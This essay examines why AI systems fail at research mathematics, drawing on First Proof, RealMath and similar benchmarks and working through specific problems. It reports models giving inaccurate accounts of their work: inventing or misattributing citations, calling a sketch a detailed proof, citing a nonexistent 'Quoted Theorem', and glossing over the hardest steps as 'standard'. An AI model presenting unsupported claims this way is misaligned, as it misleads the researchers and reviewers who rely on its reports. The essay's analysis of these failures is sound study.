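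The 99 ill-posed problems came from submissions that reviewers rejected because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. GLM-5 scored highest at 49.5%, ahead of every closed model, and Qwen3-235B scored lowest at 2.7%. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-120B identified 60.6% of the flaws at least once in three attempts, but only 55.6% with the highest effort and longest limit. Since the best and worst models are both open-weight, whether a model identifies a flaw probably depends more on how developers train it to respond than on how much mathematics its training data contains.

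### Results by field

If coverage is the main cause, scores should be lower in fields with less literature. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison. It turned theorems from research papers into 633 questions with exact answers, and gave models the text of each paper up to the theorem. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, at 49.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.5%.

o3 got more than 60% right in representation theory, number theory and partial differential equations. Its lowest score was 23.8%, on machine learning, and it was also weak on optimisation and discrete mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on machine learning and optimisation, and representation theory was among its worst fields. Machine learning has an enormous literature, so its place at the bottom of o3's results is hard to blame on thin coverage. The two companies' data could differ, but both models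 presumably trained on most of the same public papers.

These samples are small, however. Representation theory accounts for only 1.35% of the questions from 2022, a handful at most. *LemmaBench* (2026) draws its problems from newly posted papers, and in one week's set, seven of 19 fields had fewer than ten lemmas, including number theory with two. All 60 combinatorics lemmas came from five papers, so they are not independent samples of the field.

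Soohak has larger samples for some fields, but its scores don't rise consistently with the size of a field's literature. The average score across 18 models and settings was 57.8% in number theory, 31.2% in combinatorics and 14.6% in rings and algebras. Linear algebra, which almost every mathematics student learns, averaged 38.7%. These averages combine easier and harder problem sets in proportions that probably vary by field.

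RealMath's comparison of older and newer papers is better evidence for the coverage explanation. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on questions from 2025 papers, which appeared after their training ended, than on questions from 2022 papers, which they could have seen. If reading a paper once were enough to learn its theorems, the older questions should have been easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on more mathematics from shortly before their cutoff dates and so knew the newer topics better. If so, a lot of text on a topic helps more than the one paper that contains the answer. The newer questions may simply have been easier, although Zhang and colleagues consider that unlikely.

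### Rare or just hard?

Models might do badly in a small subfield for reasons unrelated to their training data. Its problems may need longer arguments or more background. Few people can write good problems there and even fewer can check them, so the problems are more likely to contain errors or rely on unstated conventions. The problems could also be easier than those in a larger subfield, since a few researchers may not have had time to answer all the easy questions.

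Benchmarks make it harder to separate these causes because they sample fields unevenly. Soohak and its companion set contain 269 number theory problems but only one each in functional analysis, operator theory and mathematical logic. The organisers initially recruited mostly in South Korea and required numerical answers, which suit number theory better than fields whose main results are constructions or inequalities. RealMath has a similar bias towards combinatorics, where papers state many exact formulas.

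A whole field is also too large a unit for measuring rarity. Combinatorics has a vast literature, but a combinatorics problem may depend on a lemma that appears in one paper. The relevant measure is how often the literature states and explains that lemma, which scores by field don't capture. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure, which is that additional papers on a topic often introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones. A fair comparison would use two problems that need equally difficult arguments, one relying on a famous theorem and the other on an obscure lemma.

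### Training on research problems

Researchers can also test this explanation by training a model on more research mathematics. *RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to collect 14,056 research-level problems from papers, workshop notes and lists of open problems. Only 8% of these problems had a known full solution, so the training data consisted of attempts at solving them, written by two open-weight models. A filter removed attempts that gave up or seemed to invent citations. The team then trained three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on 77,000 of the attempts.

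The three models' average score on three graduate and research-level benchmarks rose by 2.1 points, from 6.6% to 8.6%, a relative gain of nearly a third. Two other mathematics datasets with about the same amount of text changed the average by 0.0 and −0.5 points. All three models improved, so the gain is probably real. On Soohak's Challenge set, one of the three benchmarks, the models gained between 0.8 and 1.8 points, which is not clearly more than the variation between repeated runs.

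The training could not have taught the models many missing theorems, because two AI judges rated only 3.7% and 4.3% of a sample of the attempts as correct. The models may have learned specialist vocabulary from the problem statements, which define their terms, or picked up a wider range of approaches. Son, Yi and their co-authors suggest that research-level content and varied reasoning both contributed, but their comparisons cannot separate the two. The same training raised scores on olympiad-level problems, which rarely depend on obscure literature, by 6.9 points, more than three times the gain on research-level questions. A model the size of Kimi K3 may not benefit in the same way.

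Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini further on 500 of their RealMath questions and found no significant gain on the other 133. They concluded that the model lacked specialised knowledge or skills that such training could not easily supply. This is also a weak test of coverage, because the answers to 500 questions seldom contain the background for a different one. A better test would be to train a model on the literature of some subfields but not others of similar difficulty, and check whether it improves mainly in the subfields it was trained on.

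Some evidence supports the other prediction, that models should fail less often when they have the source. On RealMath's computer science questions, o4-mini scored 42.3% with the paper's preceding text and 21.6% without it. Some of that difference comes from notation that only the paper defines, and some from intermediate results the model could build on. Even with the text, o3 got half of the mathematics questions wrong, and an AI judge attributed most of its errors to flawed reasoning.

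## Second explanation: models miss the connection between literatures

Learning more theorems helps a model only if it can identify the one a problem needs. Theorems are published without a list of the problems they settle, and their statements use the vocabulary of their own subject, as do most of the papers that cite them. The wording of a probability question may therefore give no hint that it needs a theorem about sets of numbers. If missed connections cause the failures, models should fail even on some problems that rest on well-known results, and simply naming the result should often help.

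### Undiscovered public knowledge

People miss such connections too. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn, because the premises belong to separate fields.

Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other changes. Others reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on blood and Raynaud's. Together they suggested that fish oil might help these patients, but no citations linked the two groups of articles. Researchers at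 Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial with 32 patients. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) reports their conclusion that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the tightening of the vessels.

In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) listed seven examples of missed connections between literatures and attributed them to specialisation. A specialty that grows too large splits, so each one stays small enough to read while the number of specialties rises. The number of possible pairs rises much faster. A hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so nobody can read both literatures in every pair.

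Their software, Arrowsmith, compared the article titles of two literatures and listed the words that appeared in both, leaving out about 5,000 common ones. A person then judged which of the shared words indicated a real connection. This method suits medicine, where a term such as "blood viscosity" can appear in both literatures. In mathematics, the two literatures may share no term, and linking two results can require an object that appears in neither.

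Swanson's explanation also fits language models less well than it fits people. A specialist misses a connection because they have read only one of the two literatures. A large model has probably trained on both, so if it misses the connection, that training was not enough.

### A question about weighted random bits

Problem 3 of First Proof's June batch, the question about a divided weight, tested whether AI systems would notice a connection of this kind. In symbols, the positive weights w₁, …, wₘ add up to 1, and v₁, …, vₘ are independent random bits, each equal to 1 with probability p. The weighted sum X = w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ has mean p. The question is for which p the inequality

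P(X ≥ p) ≥ p

holds for every choice of weights.

No general bound can be better than p, because with a single weight of 1, the sum X reaches p exactly when its one bit is 1. Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, also show that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, it fails with three weights of 1/3. At least two bits must then be 1 for X to reach p, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.4 that is 0.352, which is less than p. For p between 1/2 and 1, it fails with two weights of 1/2, because both bits must be 1 and p² is less than p. At p = 1/2 the inequality holds by symmetry, since X and 1 − X have the same distribution.

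Milojević and Sudakov conjecture that the inequality holds for all p up to 1/3. Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz had already proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, in a paper on how information leaks in games. For other values they had only the weaker bound p(1 − p)/10.

### Turning the bits into sets of numbers

The Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture is stated without reference to probability. It predicts that if n real numbers add up to 0 and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the sets of k numbers have a non-negative sum. The fraction k/n cannot be raised, because if one number is n − 1 and all the others are −1, only the sets containing n − 1 have a non-negative sum, and these make up exactly k/n of the total.

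Milojević and Sudakov connect the two by putting the weights into random boxes. For example, suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and p = 1/5.

1. Write p as a fraction k/n. Here 2/10 will do, so n = 10 and k = 2.
2. Put each weight into one of n boxes, choosing the box at random and independently for each weight.
3. Choose k of the boxes at random and add up their contents. Each weight is in a chosen box with probability k/n = p, independently of the others, so this total has the same distribution as X.
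4. Subtract 1/n from the contents of every box. The contents added up to 1, so the n new numbers add up to 0.
5. Apply the conjecture to the new numbers. A set of k boxes has a non-negative new sum exactly when its original contents come to at least k/n, which is p. However the weights fell, the chosen boxes therefore hold at least p with probability at least k/n, which is again p.

In the example there are 45 pairs of boxes, and the conjecture guarantees that at least nine of them hold 0.2 or more.

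| How the three weights fall | Probability | Pairs of boxes holding at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All in one box | 0.01 | 9 of 45 |
| Two together, one apart | 0.27 | 17 of 45 |
| All in different boxes | 0.72 | 24 of 45 |

Averaging over the three rows gives 0.488. A direct calculation gives the same value, since here X falls below 0.2 only if all three bits are 0, so the probability that X is at least 0.2 is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. In the first row, the new numbers are 0.9 once and −0.1 nine times, which is the conjecture's worst case divided by ten. This row also corresponds to the worst case of the probability problem, a single weight of 1.

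When only one box is chosen (k = 1), the argument needs no conjecture. If n numbers add up to 0, the largest cannot be negative, so at least one of the n boxes qualifies. This covers p = 1/n. Milojević and Sudakov say the work on information leakage inspired their proof. Choosing k boxes instead of one extends the method to other fractions, but the argument then needs the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture.

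### How Pokrovskiy's theorem gives 10⁻⁴⁶

Mathematicians have proved the conjecture only when n is much larger than k, or when k divides n. Alon, Huang and Sudakov proved it for n ≥ 33k² in *Nonnegative k-sums, fractional covers, and probability of small deviations* (2011). Through the box argument, their result settles p = 2/n for n ≥ 132 and p = 3/n for n ≥ 297. The fractions that qualify approach 0 as k grows, so the theorem settles many separate values of p but no continuous range.

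Alexey Pokrovskiy's later theorem requires only n > 10⁴⁶k, so it covers every fraction k/n below 10⁻⁴⁶, however large k is. For an irrational p in the same range, Milojević and Sudakov take fractions that approach p from below. Raising the probability of each bit cannot decrease X, so the bound for each fraction also holds at p, and these bounds converge to p.

A proof of the full conjecture would extend the result to p = 1/4. It would not be enough to reach 1/3, because the conjecture's conclusion is false when n is only slightly more than 3k. Suppose three of the numbers are −1 and the rest share a total of 3 equally. When n = 3.1k and both are large, about 31.1% of the sets have a non-negative sum, which is less than k/n, about 32.3%. With enough boxes, the box experiment never produces numbers like these, because at most m boxes hold any weight and most are empty. Milojević and Sudakov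 therefore propose a restricted version of the conjecture, for lists that have few non-negative numbers and whose negative numbers are all equal. Proving that version would extend the result to every p below 1/3.

### What the four systems wrote

None of the four systems that First Proof tested in June 2026 earned credit for the connection. In their summaries of the referee reports, Abouzaid and colleagues fault the submissions from ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro for missing it.

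ProofCouncil came closest. Its main tool was a criterion about colourings which, after a trivial rescaling, is an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The system did most of the translation but did not identify the translated statement as a known conjecture. Doing so could have led it to Pokrovskiy's theorem. The test rules allowed systems to fetch papers from the web, and ProofCouncil's attempt at this problem cost $712, more than its attempt at any other except Guth's.

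ProofCouncil still passed. It found the counterexamples above 1/3 and proved the inequality for p = 1/n and, when n is at least 6, for p = 2/n. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and new, and recommended minor revisions. The proof covers values such as 2/7 and 2/9, which are far larger than 10⁻⁴⁶, while the human proof covers a tiny continuous range. Neither result contains the other, and the full problem is still open.

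Seeing the connection would also have changed ProofCouncil's paper. The box argument and the 2011 theorem of Alon, Huang and Sudakov together imply the inequality for p = 2/n with n at least 132, which covers all but finitely many of the values in the paper's new family.

The UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro both tried to prove the inequality for every p up to 1/3, and the editors rejected both proofs. Each proof relied on two lemmas attributed to the literature, one comparing a weighted sum with a sum of equal weights and the other estimating the equal-weight case. The cited sources do not appear to contain either lemma. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA comparison. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of GPT-5.5 Pro's comparison would be a version of an open conjecture by Endre Csóka, which is probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. Both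 proofs failed mainly because they claimed too much. Making the connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture would not have rescued them, because even the full conjecture covers p only up to 1/4.

Momus reproduced the known argument for p = 1/n without citing it. It then conjectured that the only values of p that work are 0 and those of the form 1/n. ProofCouncil's result for p = 2/7 disproves this conjecture.

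Experts did not find the connection easily either. Milojević and Sudakov call it unexpected, "at least to us". Noga Alon had co-written both the paper on information leakage and the 2011 paper on the conjecture, which Sudakov also co-wrote. The 2011 paper connects the conjecture with the probability that a sum of independent variables exceeds its expectation by a given amount, so a related connection had been in print for 15 years. After finishing their paper, Milojević and Sudakov learned that Csóka had also derived probabilistic inequalities from generalisations of the conjecture.

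Poor coverage is a less likely cause here than in many other failures. The conjecture is almost 40 years old and several well-known combinatorialists have written about it, so the models had probably learned it. However, the published results do not include a simple test of whether each model can state the conjecture when given its name.

### Combining facts learned separately

Experiments with much simpler facts suggest why a model might know both halves of an argument and not join them. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Those models are now old, and writing out their reasoning before answering helps newer ones recall much of what they cannot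 produce directly. Direction still matters for theorems, because a textbook usually goes from hypotheses to conclusion, while someone solving a problem starts from the conclusion they want.

Later work looked at questions that need two facts, such as who married the singer of a particular song. A model that answers at once has to identify the singer internally, then the spouse. It processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers produced. In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues found that models sometimes identify the singer too late in the stack for the remaining layers to look up the spouse. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer could correct up to 66% of the failures they studied.

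Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested the same ability with invented facts, so that the models could not have seen the combined answer before. When the two facts appeared in separate training documents, models including GPT-4o did no better than chance without written reasoning. They succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step, or when both facts had appeared together in training. In a later version of the study, however, models could also combine one invented fact with one they already knew.

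The separate-documents result resembles Swanson's isolated literatures because both facts are available, but no text contains them together. The comparison has limits, because the systems in First Proof wrote long chains of reasoning before they answered. Written reasoning helps most when the intermediate step is easy to name, such as the singer in the example. In Problem 3 the intermediate step is an experiment with boxes that is not in the question, so a model has to invent it before writing it down. Even then the model must recall the conjecture from the new wording. ProofCouncil reached an equivalent criterion and still did not recall the conjecture.

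### Searching for a theorem in other words

Search tools can make up for a model's weak recall, but only with a suitable query. First Proof's statement of Problem 3 contains the words "Bernoulli", "random variables" and "probability", while the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture is about subsets of size k. The terms the two statements share, such as "real numbers" and "sum", appear in a vast number of papers, so a keyword search built from the problem is unlikely to rank the conjecture highly.

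Such a search would more probably return results that look relevant but do not apply. One candidate is Stephen Samuels' 1960s conjecture about sums of independent non-negative random variables. Its wording is far closer to Problem 3 than that of the conjecture that helps, and in June Milojević and Sudakov described it as closely related to their question and still widely open. Ling has since proved it in *On Samuels' Conjecture* (2026), using GPT-5.6 Sol for mathematical discussions. The theorem gives the smallest possible probability that the sum stays below a threshold, given the mean of each variable, but Problem 3 needs an upper bound on that probability. The theorem also requires the threshold to be above the total mean, and in Problem 3 the two are equal.

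Similarity search, which relies on embedding models, can match "random bits" with "Bernoulli variables". It does less well when two statements describe the same fact in terms from different theories, as the test by Ye and colleagues showed.

Newer tools try to search by meaning. TheoremSearch, released in early 2026, covers more than nine million theorems. A language model writes a short plain-language description of each one, and the tool compares the user's query with these descriptions instead of the original notation. On queries written by mathematicians, it found the wanted theorem more often than existing search tools. But mathematicians who write such queries already have some idea of the theorem they need. It is harder to work out what kind of theorem is missing, and in the Re²Math test even the best model seldom filled the gap.

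A system could also search again each time it rewrites the problem. ProofCouncil's colouring criterion would probably have been a much better query than the original question, because it was closer to the language of the conjecture.

### When systems did make the connection

In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues, who organised First Proof, described frontier systems as "highly capable" of searching the literature and of translating questions from one format to another, so they did not think translation was a general weakness.

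The June results partly support them. Three systems solved Schwartz's Problem 2 by translating his published proof, although the problem does not mention Möbius bands. It describes an infinite strip, a map that slides the strip along and flips it over, and a triangulation that the map preserves. Two of the systems reused the paper's labels B, T, D and H, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that neither cited the paper.

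This connection was easier to find than the one in Problem 3, because a system that knew Schwartz's theorem had two strong clues. First, a standard way to construct a Möbius band is to take a strip and treat two points as the same if a slide and flip carries one to the other. Second, the problem states its answer, √3, which is the constant in the theorem.

In Problem 1, on computability theory, referees found that the solutions from GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness resembled arguments from work by Dan Turetsky, which neither solution cited. They thought it reasonably likely that the systems had been exposed to this work, partly because the problem shares keywords with the title of one of Turetsky's papers. Problem 3 had no such overlap in vocabulary. The contributors do not mention Turetsky in their account of the solution to Problem 1, so the systems may have used a connection that the contributors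 did not.

Problem 9 required several ingredients from algebraic combinatorics, including what its contributors call a "trick" from John Lentfer's doctoral research. They expected the proof to be fairly short once the ingredients were combined. Three systems passed, and their solutions differed from the contributors' and from one another's. GPT-5.5 Pro's proof clearly used Lentfer's work but did not cite it for the relevant lemma. AI systems have also found published solutions to several Erdős problems that were still marked as open on a public list.

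These successes make it unlikely that AI systems are generally unable to connect literatures. They fit the narrower claim that systems often make the connection when the problem shares terms, objects or a distinctive constant with the published work, but are more likely to miss it when they must first construct the link. Only Problem 3 clearly illustrates such a miss, and it comes from a batch that First Proof had already screened for connections that models find easily.

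Missing citations are also poor evidence of a missed connection, since several June systems used papers they did not credit. In October, GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right, but First Proof reported that only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. The evidence is stronger for Problem 3, where ProofCouncil's proof covered only a few families of fractions, although Pokrovskiy's theorem would have given it a continuous range.

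## Third explanation: finding the result is not the hard part

The third explanation is that models are good at finding and adapting related work but fail at the step that the literature does not supply. In many of the failures First Proof reports, the system had found the relevant literature, and sometimes the right strategy, before its proof failed. If this explanation is right, models do best on problems that truly restate known results, and many reported failures involve problems that only resemble known results.

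The successes fit this account. Of the two February questions that public models answered correctly, one was the fourth-order version of a theorem its contributor had already published for the third order. The main idea for the other was in an older paper. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues observed that AI systems tended to do best when a problem was structurally similar to published results, as Schwartz's Problem 2 was. If the explanation is right, giving a system the right source will often not be enough, and proofs will fail at steps nobody has published.

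### Hairer's problem

Martin Hairer's question in the February batch concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory over extremely rough random fields. Adding a fixed smooth function ψ to every field shifts the distribution. Hairer asks whether the original and shifted distributions are equivalent, meaning that they give probability zero to exactly the same events.

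Distributions that look almost identical can fail this test. If someone flips a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at 50%. For a slightly biased coin, it might settle at 51%. The long-run share separates the two coins with certainty, which no finite number of flips can do. Each distribution therefore gives probability zero to an event that is certain under the other. Mathematicians call such distributions mutually singular.

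Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that the original and shifted Φ⁴₃ measures are mutually singular by finding a quantity that works like the long-run share of heads. They smooth each field, keeping more detail as a number N grows, and average a corrected version of the field's cube against ψ. They then divide this average by (log N)^(3/4). The result tends to 0 under the original measure. Under the shifted measure it tends to infinity, because the shift adds a term to the average that grows at least as fast as log N.

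A very short sketch of a proof had been on Hairer's homepage for some time. Abouzaid and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro quoted this note and described it as a detailed proof. The model had found the result but supplied none of the missing argument.

Some other runs got the answer wrong because they started from the false claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field, a simpler measure without interactions. A smooth shift turns the free field into an equivalent measure, so if the claim were true, the same would hold for Φ⁴₃. The deduction is valid, but the equivalence with the free field holds only in two dimensions, not three. Hairer's question is interesting because this leaves open whether a smooth shift still turns Φ⁴₃ into an equivalent measure.

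Filling the gap in the sketch is hard because the most tempting argument does not work. That argument is to write a formal expression for the density of the shifted measure relative to the original, notice that a term in it diverges, and conclude that the measures are mutually singular. The conclusion is correct, but the divergence doesn't prove it. Hairer and Peroni give a simple counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1, with densities proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)). As n grows, the exponent oscillates more strongly and has no limit, but the distributions converge to the uniform one because their peaks become more numerous and spread evenly over the interval.

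### Guth's problem and an invented theorem

In Problem 4 of the June batch, Larry Guth asked when one four-dimensional box can map onto another without enlarging any area. The box R has sides R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄, and S has sides S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. The map must send the boundary of R to the boundary of S and have degree 1, which means roughly that it covers S once. A map that enlarges no area cannot enlarge volume either, so R must have at least the volume of S.

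Guth's proposition is stronger when R is much thinner than S, meaning that R₁ ≤ kS₁ for a certain constant k. In that case at least one of two things must be true:

- R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄
- the volume of R is more than k√(S₃/S₂) times the volume of S

If S measures 1 × 1 × L × L, for example, its volume is L², and the second condition requires R's volume to exceed kL^2.5.

GPT-5.5 Pro claimed to prove this by deducing the answer from a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to the problem. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by Guth, but the paper contains no such statement. The proof therefore assumes what it was supposed to establish, and all three referees noticed the error.

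The real paper, *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles* (Guth, 2007), covers a related problem. It determines, up to constant factors, when one box can be embedded in another without shrinking the area of any surface (or, more generally, the volume of any k-dimensional surface). The inverse of such an embedding maps part of R onto S without enlarging any area, but the map in Problem 4 must be defined on all of R.

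That difference matters because the proposition is false for maps from part of R. When S measures 1 × 1 × L × L and L is large, the 2007 theorem guarantees that S embeds in some boxes R that violate both of the conditions above and have volume only a constant times L². A correct quotation of the 2007 theorem therefore could not have proved the proposition. The proof needs an argument that uses the rest of the box, and Guth had not published one.

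The other systems failed in different ways. ProofCouncil went somewhat beyond the existing literature and reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, which it openly left unproved. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. Doubling every side length of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every scale.

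### Everywhere and almost everywhere

Problem 5 of the same batch describes a random curve fixed at height zero at both ends. The curve smooths out as heat does, while random noise disturbs it at every point. It also gets an upward push wherever its height is exactly zero. The problem is to prove or disprove that the curve has at most one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over curves that stays the same as time passes.

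GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof. It correctly established that an invariant measure, μ, exists. To show that μ is the only one, the proof needed absolute continuity with respect to μ from every starting curve, meaning that any event with probability zero under μ also has probability zero for the later curve. The theorem it cited guarantees this only from almost every starting curve, where the exceptions form a set with probability zero under μ. The model quoted the theorem as if it had no exceptions.

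A system that has two states, A and B, and never moves between them shows why the exceptions matter. The measure μ that puts all its weight on A is invariant, and so is the measure that puts all its weight on B. A system that starts in A stays there, so the condition holds for A, and B is a permitted exception because μ gives it probability zero. The "almost every" version of the theorem is therefore true even though there are two invariant measures. The "every" version rules this case out, because a system that starts in B stays there, and μ gives B probability zero.

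Through this misquotation, GPT-5.5 Pro assumed that the possibility at issue in the problem could not occur. In its solution, the model had called absolute continuity from every starting point the "key point". The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

ProofCouncil, which relies mainly on the same model, produced a correct proof by a new route. Its central lemma shows that the push at height zero has only a small effect. The proof of this lemma uses Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, which controls a process by combining estimates over short time intervals. ProofCouncil then uses Girsanov's theorem, a standard way to compare random processes with different drifts, to relate the curve to one without the push, whose behaviour is well understood. The problem's contributors had written that the push seemed too irregular for some methods, including one based on Girsanov's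 theorem. They took four to five weeks to find their own proof, which uses the sewing lemma differently and establishes a somewhat weaker intermediate result. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro did not fail simply because it lacked knowledge. ProofCouncil spent $313 on the problem, against $11 for the single prompt, and much of the extra money went on more calls to GPT-5.5 Pro. But ProofCouncil also called other models, and each system was run only once, so luck could explain the difference.

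### Detailed where it is easy

Across the June batch, the referees repeatedly found that solutions worked through routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones. For example, the UCLA harness justified the identity (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1 in one solution to Problem 9. Some solutions attributed the crucial claim to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain it.

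Problem 8, on matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), shows the pattern. Its contributors predicted that an advanced system would have a 60–70% chance of constructing the required map but only a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. GPT-5.5 Pro wrote at length about the easy material but gave the crucial step one vague paragraph, citing important works that were irrelevant to it. ProofCouncil stated that the fact it needed was already in the literature, but one of its two sources proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true, but nobody had published it, and they expected a proof to take substantial work.

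Problem 10 is a better test of the explanation because it is closer to a reformulation. Its solution adapts a published argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro both found a workable approach but failed in execution, because neither proved the technical results the approach depends on. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's version.

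The February attempts contain similar cases. On Paul Nelson's question in representation theory, GPT-5.2 Pro made a suitable choice of function and, as Nelson had done, reduced the problem to its key point, finding a second function for which a certain integral is not zero. The model tried to prevent cancellation by making the quantity inside the integral constant wherever it was not zero, which is impossible. Even in the simplest case, the integral adds up complex numbers that point in different directions, and showing that they don't cancel takes a nontrivial argument. The model justified its choice with a "standard" existence result that, according to Nelson, never holds.

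On Mohammed Abouzaid's question, models correctly smoothed a surface near each of its corners. In one attempt, this changed the shape near the edges, so the step meant to smooth them no longer applied.

Bad citations were more common in failed proofs. In June the referees found a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in at least 13 of the 39 solutions. These were 10 of the 22 that failed and 3 of the 17 that passed. The referees may have checked citations more closely in proofs that seemed wrong, but in several cases the bad citation appeared exactly where the proof was missing an argument.

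Checking citations would not catch all such gaps. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the February questions. They confirmed no invented citations, but every proof relied on at least one important unjustified claim. In one run on Hairer's problem, the model called the false equivalence with the free field "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". A tool that searched for phrases like this and had a second model judge them caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had applied a theorem or formula outside the conditions where it holds, without using such a phrase. The sample is tiny and the model is much weaker than the ones First Proof tested, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

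Models are also poor at noticing gaps in their own work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports an experiment with the Ansatz harness in which the agents that wrote proofs also reviewed them, and they rejected only three of 831 submissions. A separate model re-examined 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20. One of these rejections undid a supposed solution to Problem 5. The 206 were not a random sample, and no expert checked which reviewer was right.

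### Failed search or failed proof?

An invented citation may be a sign that a search failed. A model that cannot find a lemma its proof needs may state the lemma anyway and attach a plausible source. To classify such a failure, we have to check whether a real theorem could have filled the gap.

As far as anyone knows, there is no published proof for Problem 4 or for the fact that ProofCouncil needed in Problem 8. Better search would have exposed the false citations but would not have supplied the proofs. In Problem 3, on weighted random bits, the two systems that misattributed lemmas also missed the useful published theorem.

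Problem 5 is harder to classify. Judged by the whole proof, GPT-5.5 Pro's failure was in execution, because its plan was reasonable and one step was wrong. But that step is a small problem of its own, and ProofCouncil solved it with Lê's lemma, which the contributors describe as not standard in the area. The failure can therefore also be seen as a missed connection between the step and the lemma. Many hard steps in mathematics can be seen in both ways, so the two explanations overlap more than their definitions suggest.

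First Proof's design also favours the third explanation. The organisers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight and screened out easy reformulations, so the remaining failures were likely to occur at steps the literature does not supply. By contrast, in tests built around retrieval, such as Re²Math, even the best model seldom found a suitable published theorem.

### After June

The October batch gives some evidence that execution failures became less common in the strongest systems. GPT-6 Astra fell below the pass mark on three problems, and ProofCouncil, which uses it as a base model, passed all three. The base model could probably do much of the work, and ProofCouncil passed because of extra attempts and checking. Yet ProofCouncil failed a problem on geodesic boundaries that GPT-6 Astra had passed with a single prompt, so more checking does not always help.

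First Proof reported that frontier models cited the literature substantially better than before, but that their exposition remained weak. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for their writing. In its summary of the referee reports, First Proof does not specify whether the wrong proofs again passed over their hardest steps. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten problems despite the new penalty for wrong answers, and failed three.

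Errors also turn up in results that companies choose to publish. On October 6, OpenAI released proofs for 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs within four days, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. Those 17 proofs are under 5% of the total, but that figure is weak evidence of how often the model's attempts fail. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release doesn't show how many of the others it failed to solve for lack of an idea and how many because of a faulty step.

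*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI had missed in its internal review. The main conclusions survived revision, so the mistakes were faults in execution.

Other errors invalidated the proof as written. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. Codex, another AI system, reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then found a major error in it. After GPT-6 Pro revised the draft, ChatGPT and Codex checked it three more times without reporting a problem. OSVerify then found a second error, which invalidated the revised proof too.

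## Fourth explanation: the way the test is run produces the failures

A benchmark records a failure whenever a model's answer does not match the official one. The model may have run out of tokens, had no computer for a long calculation, or had only one attempt at a question that it gets right half the time. Sometimes the official answer is wrong. Organisers often keep a question only if models have already failed on it, which lowers those models' scores. In all these cases, a model can recall the relevant theorem, recognise that it applies, reason well and still be marked wrong.

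If the way the test is run produces the failures, the same model should score very differently under different test conditions. Two collections of research mathematics, Benchmarks in Leipzig and FrontierMath, allow that comparison. Both require a final answer, such as a number or a formula, so neither measures how well models write proofs.

### A hundred questions from Leipzig

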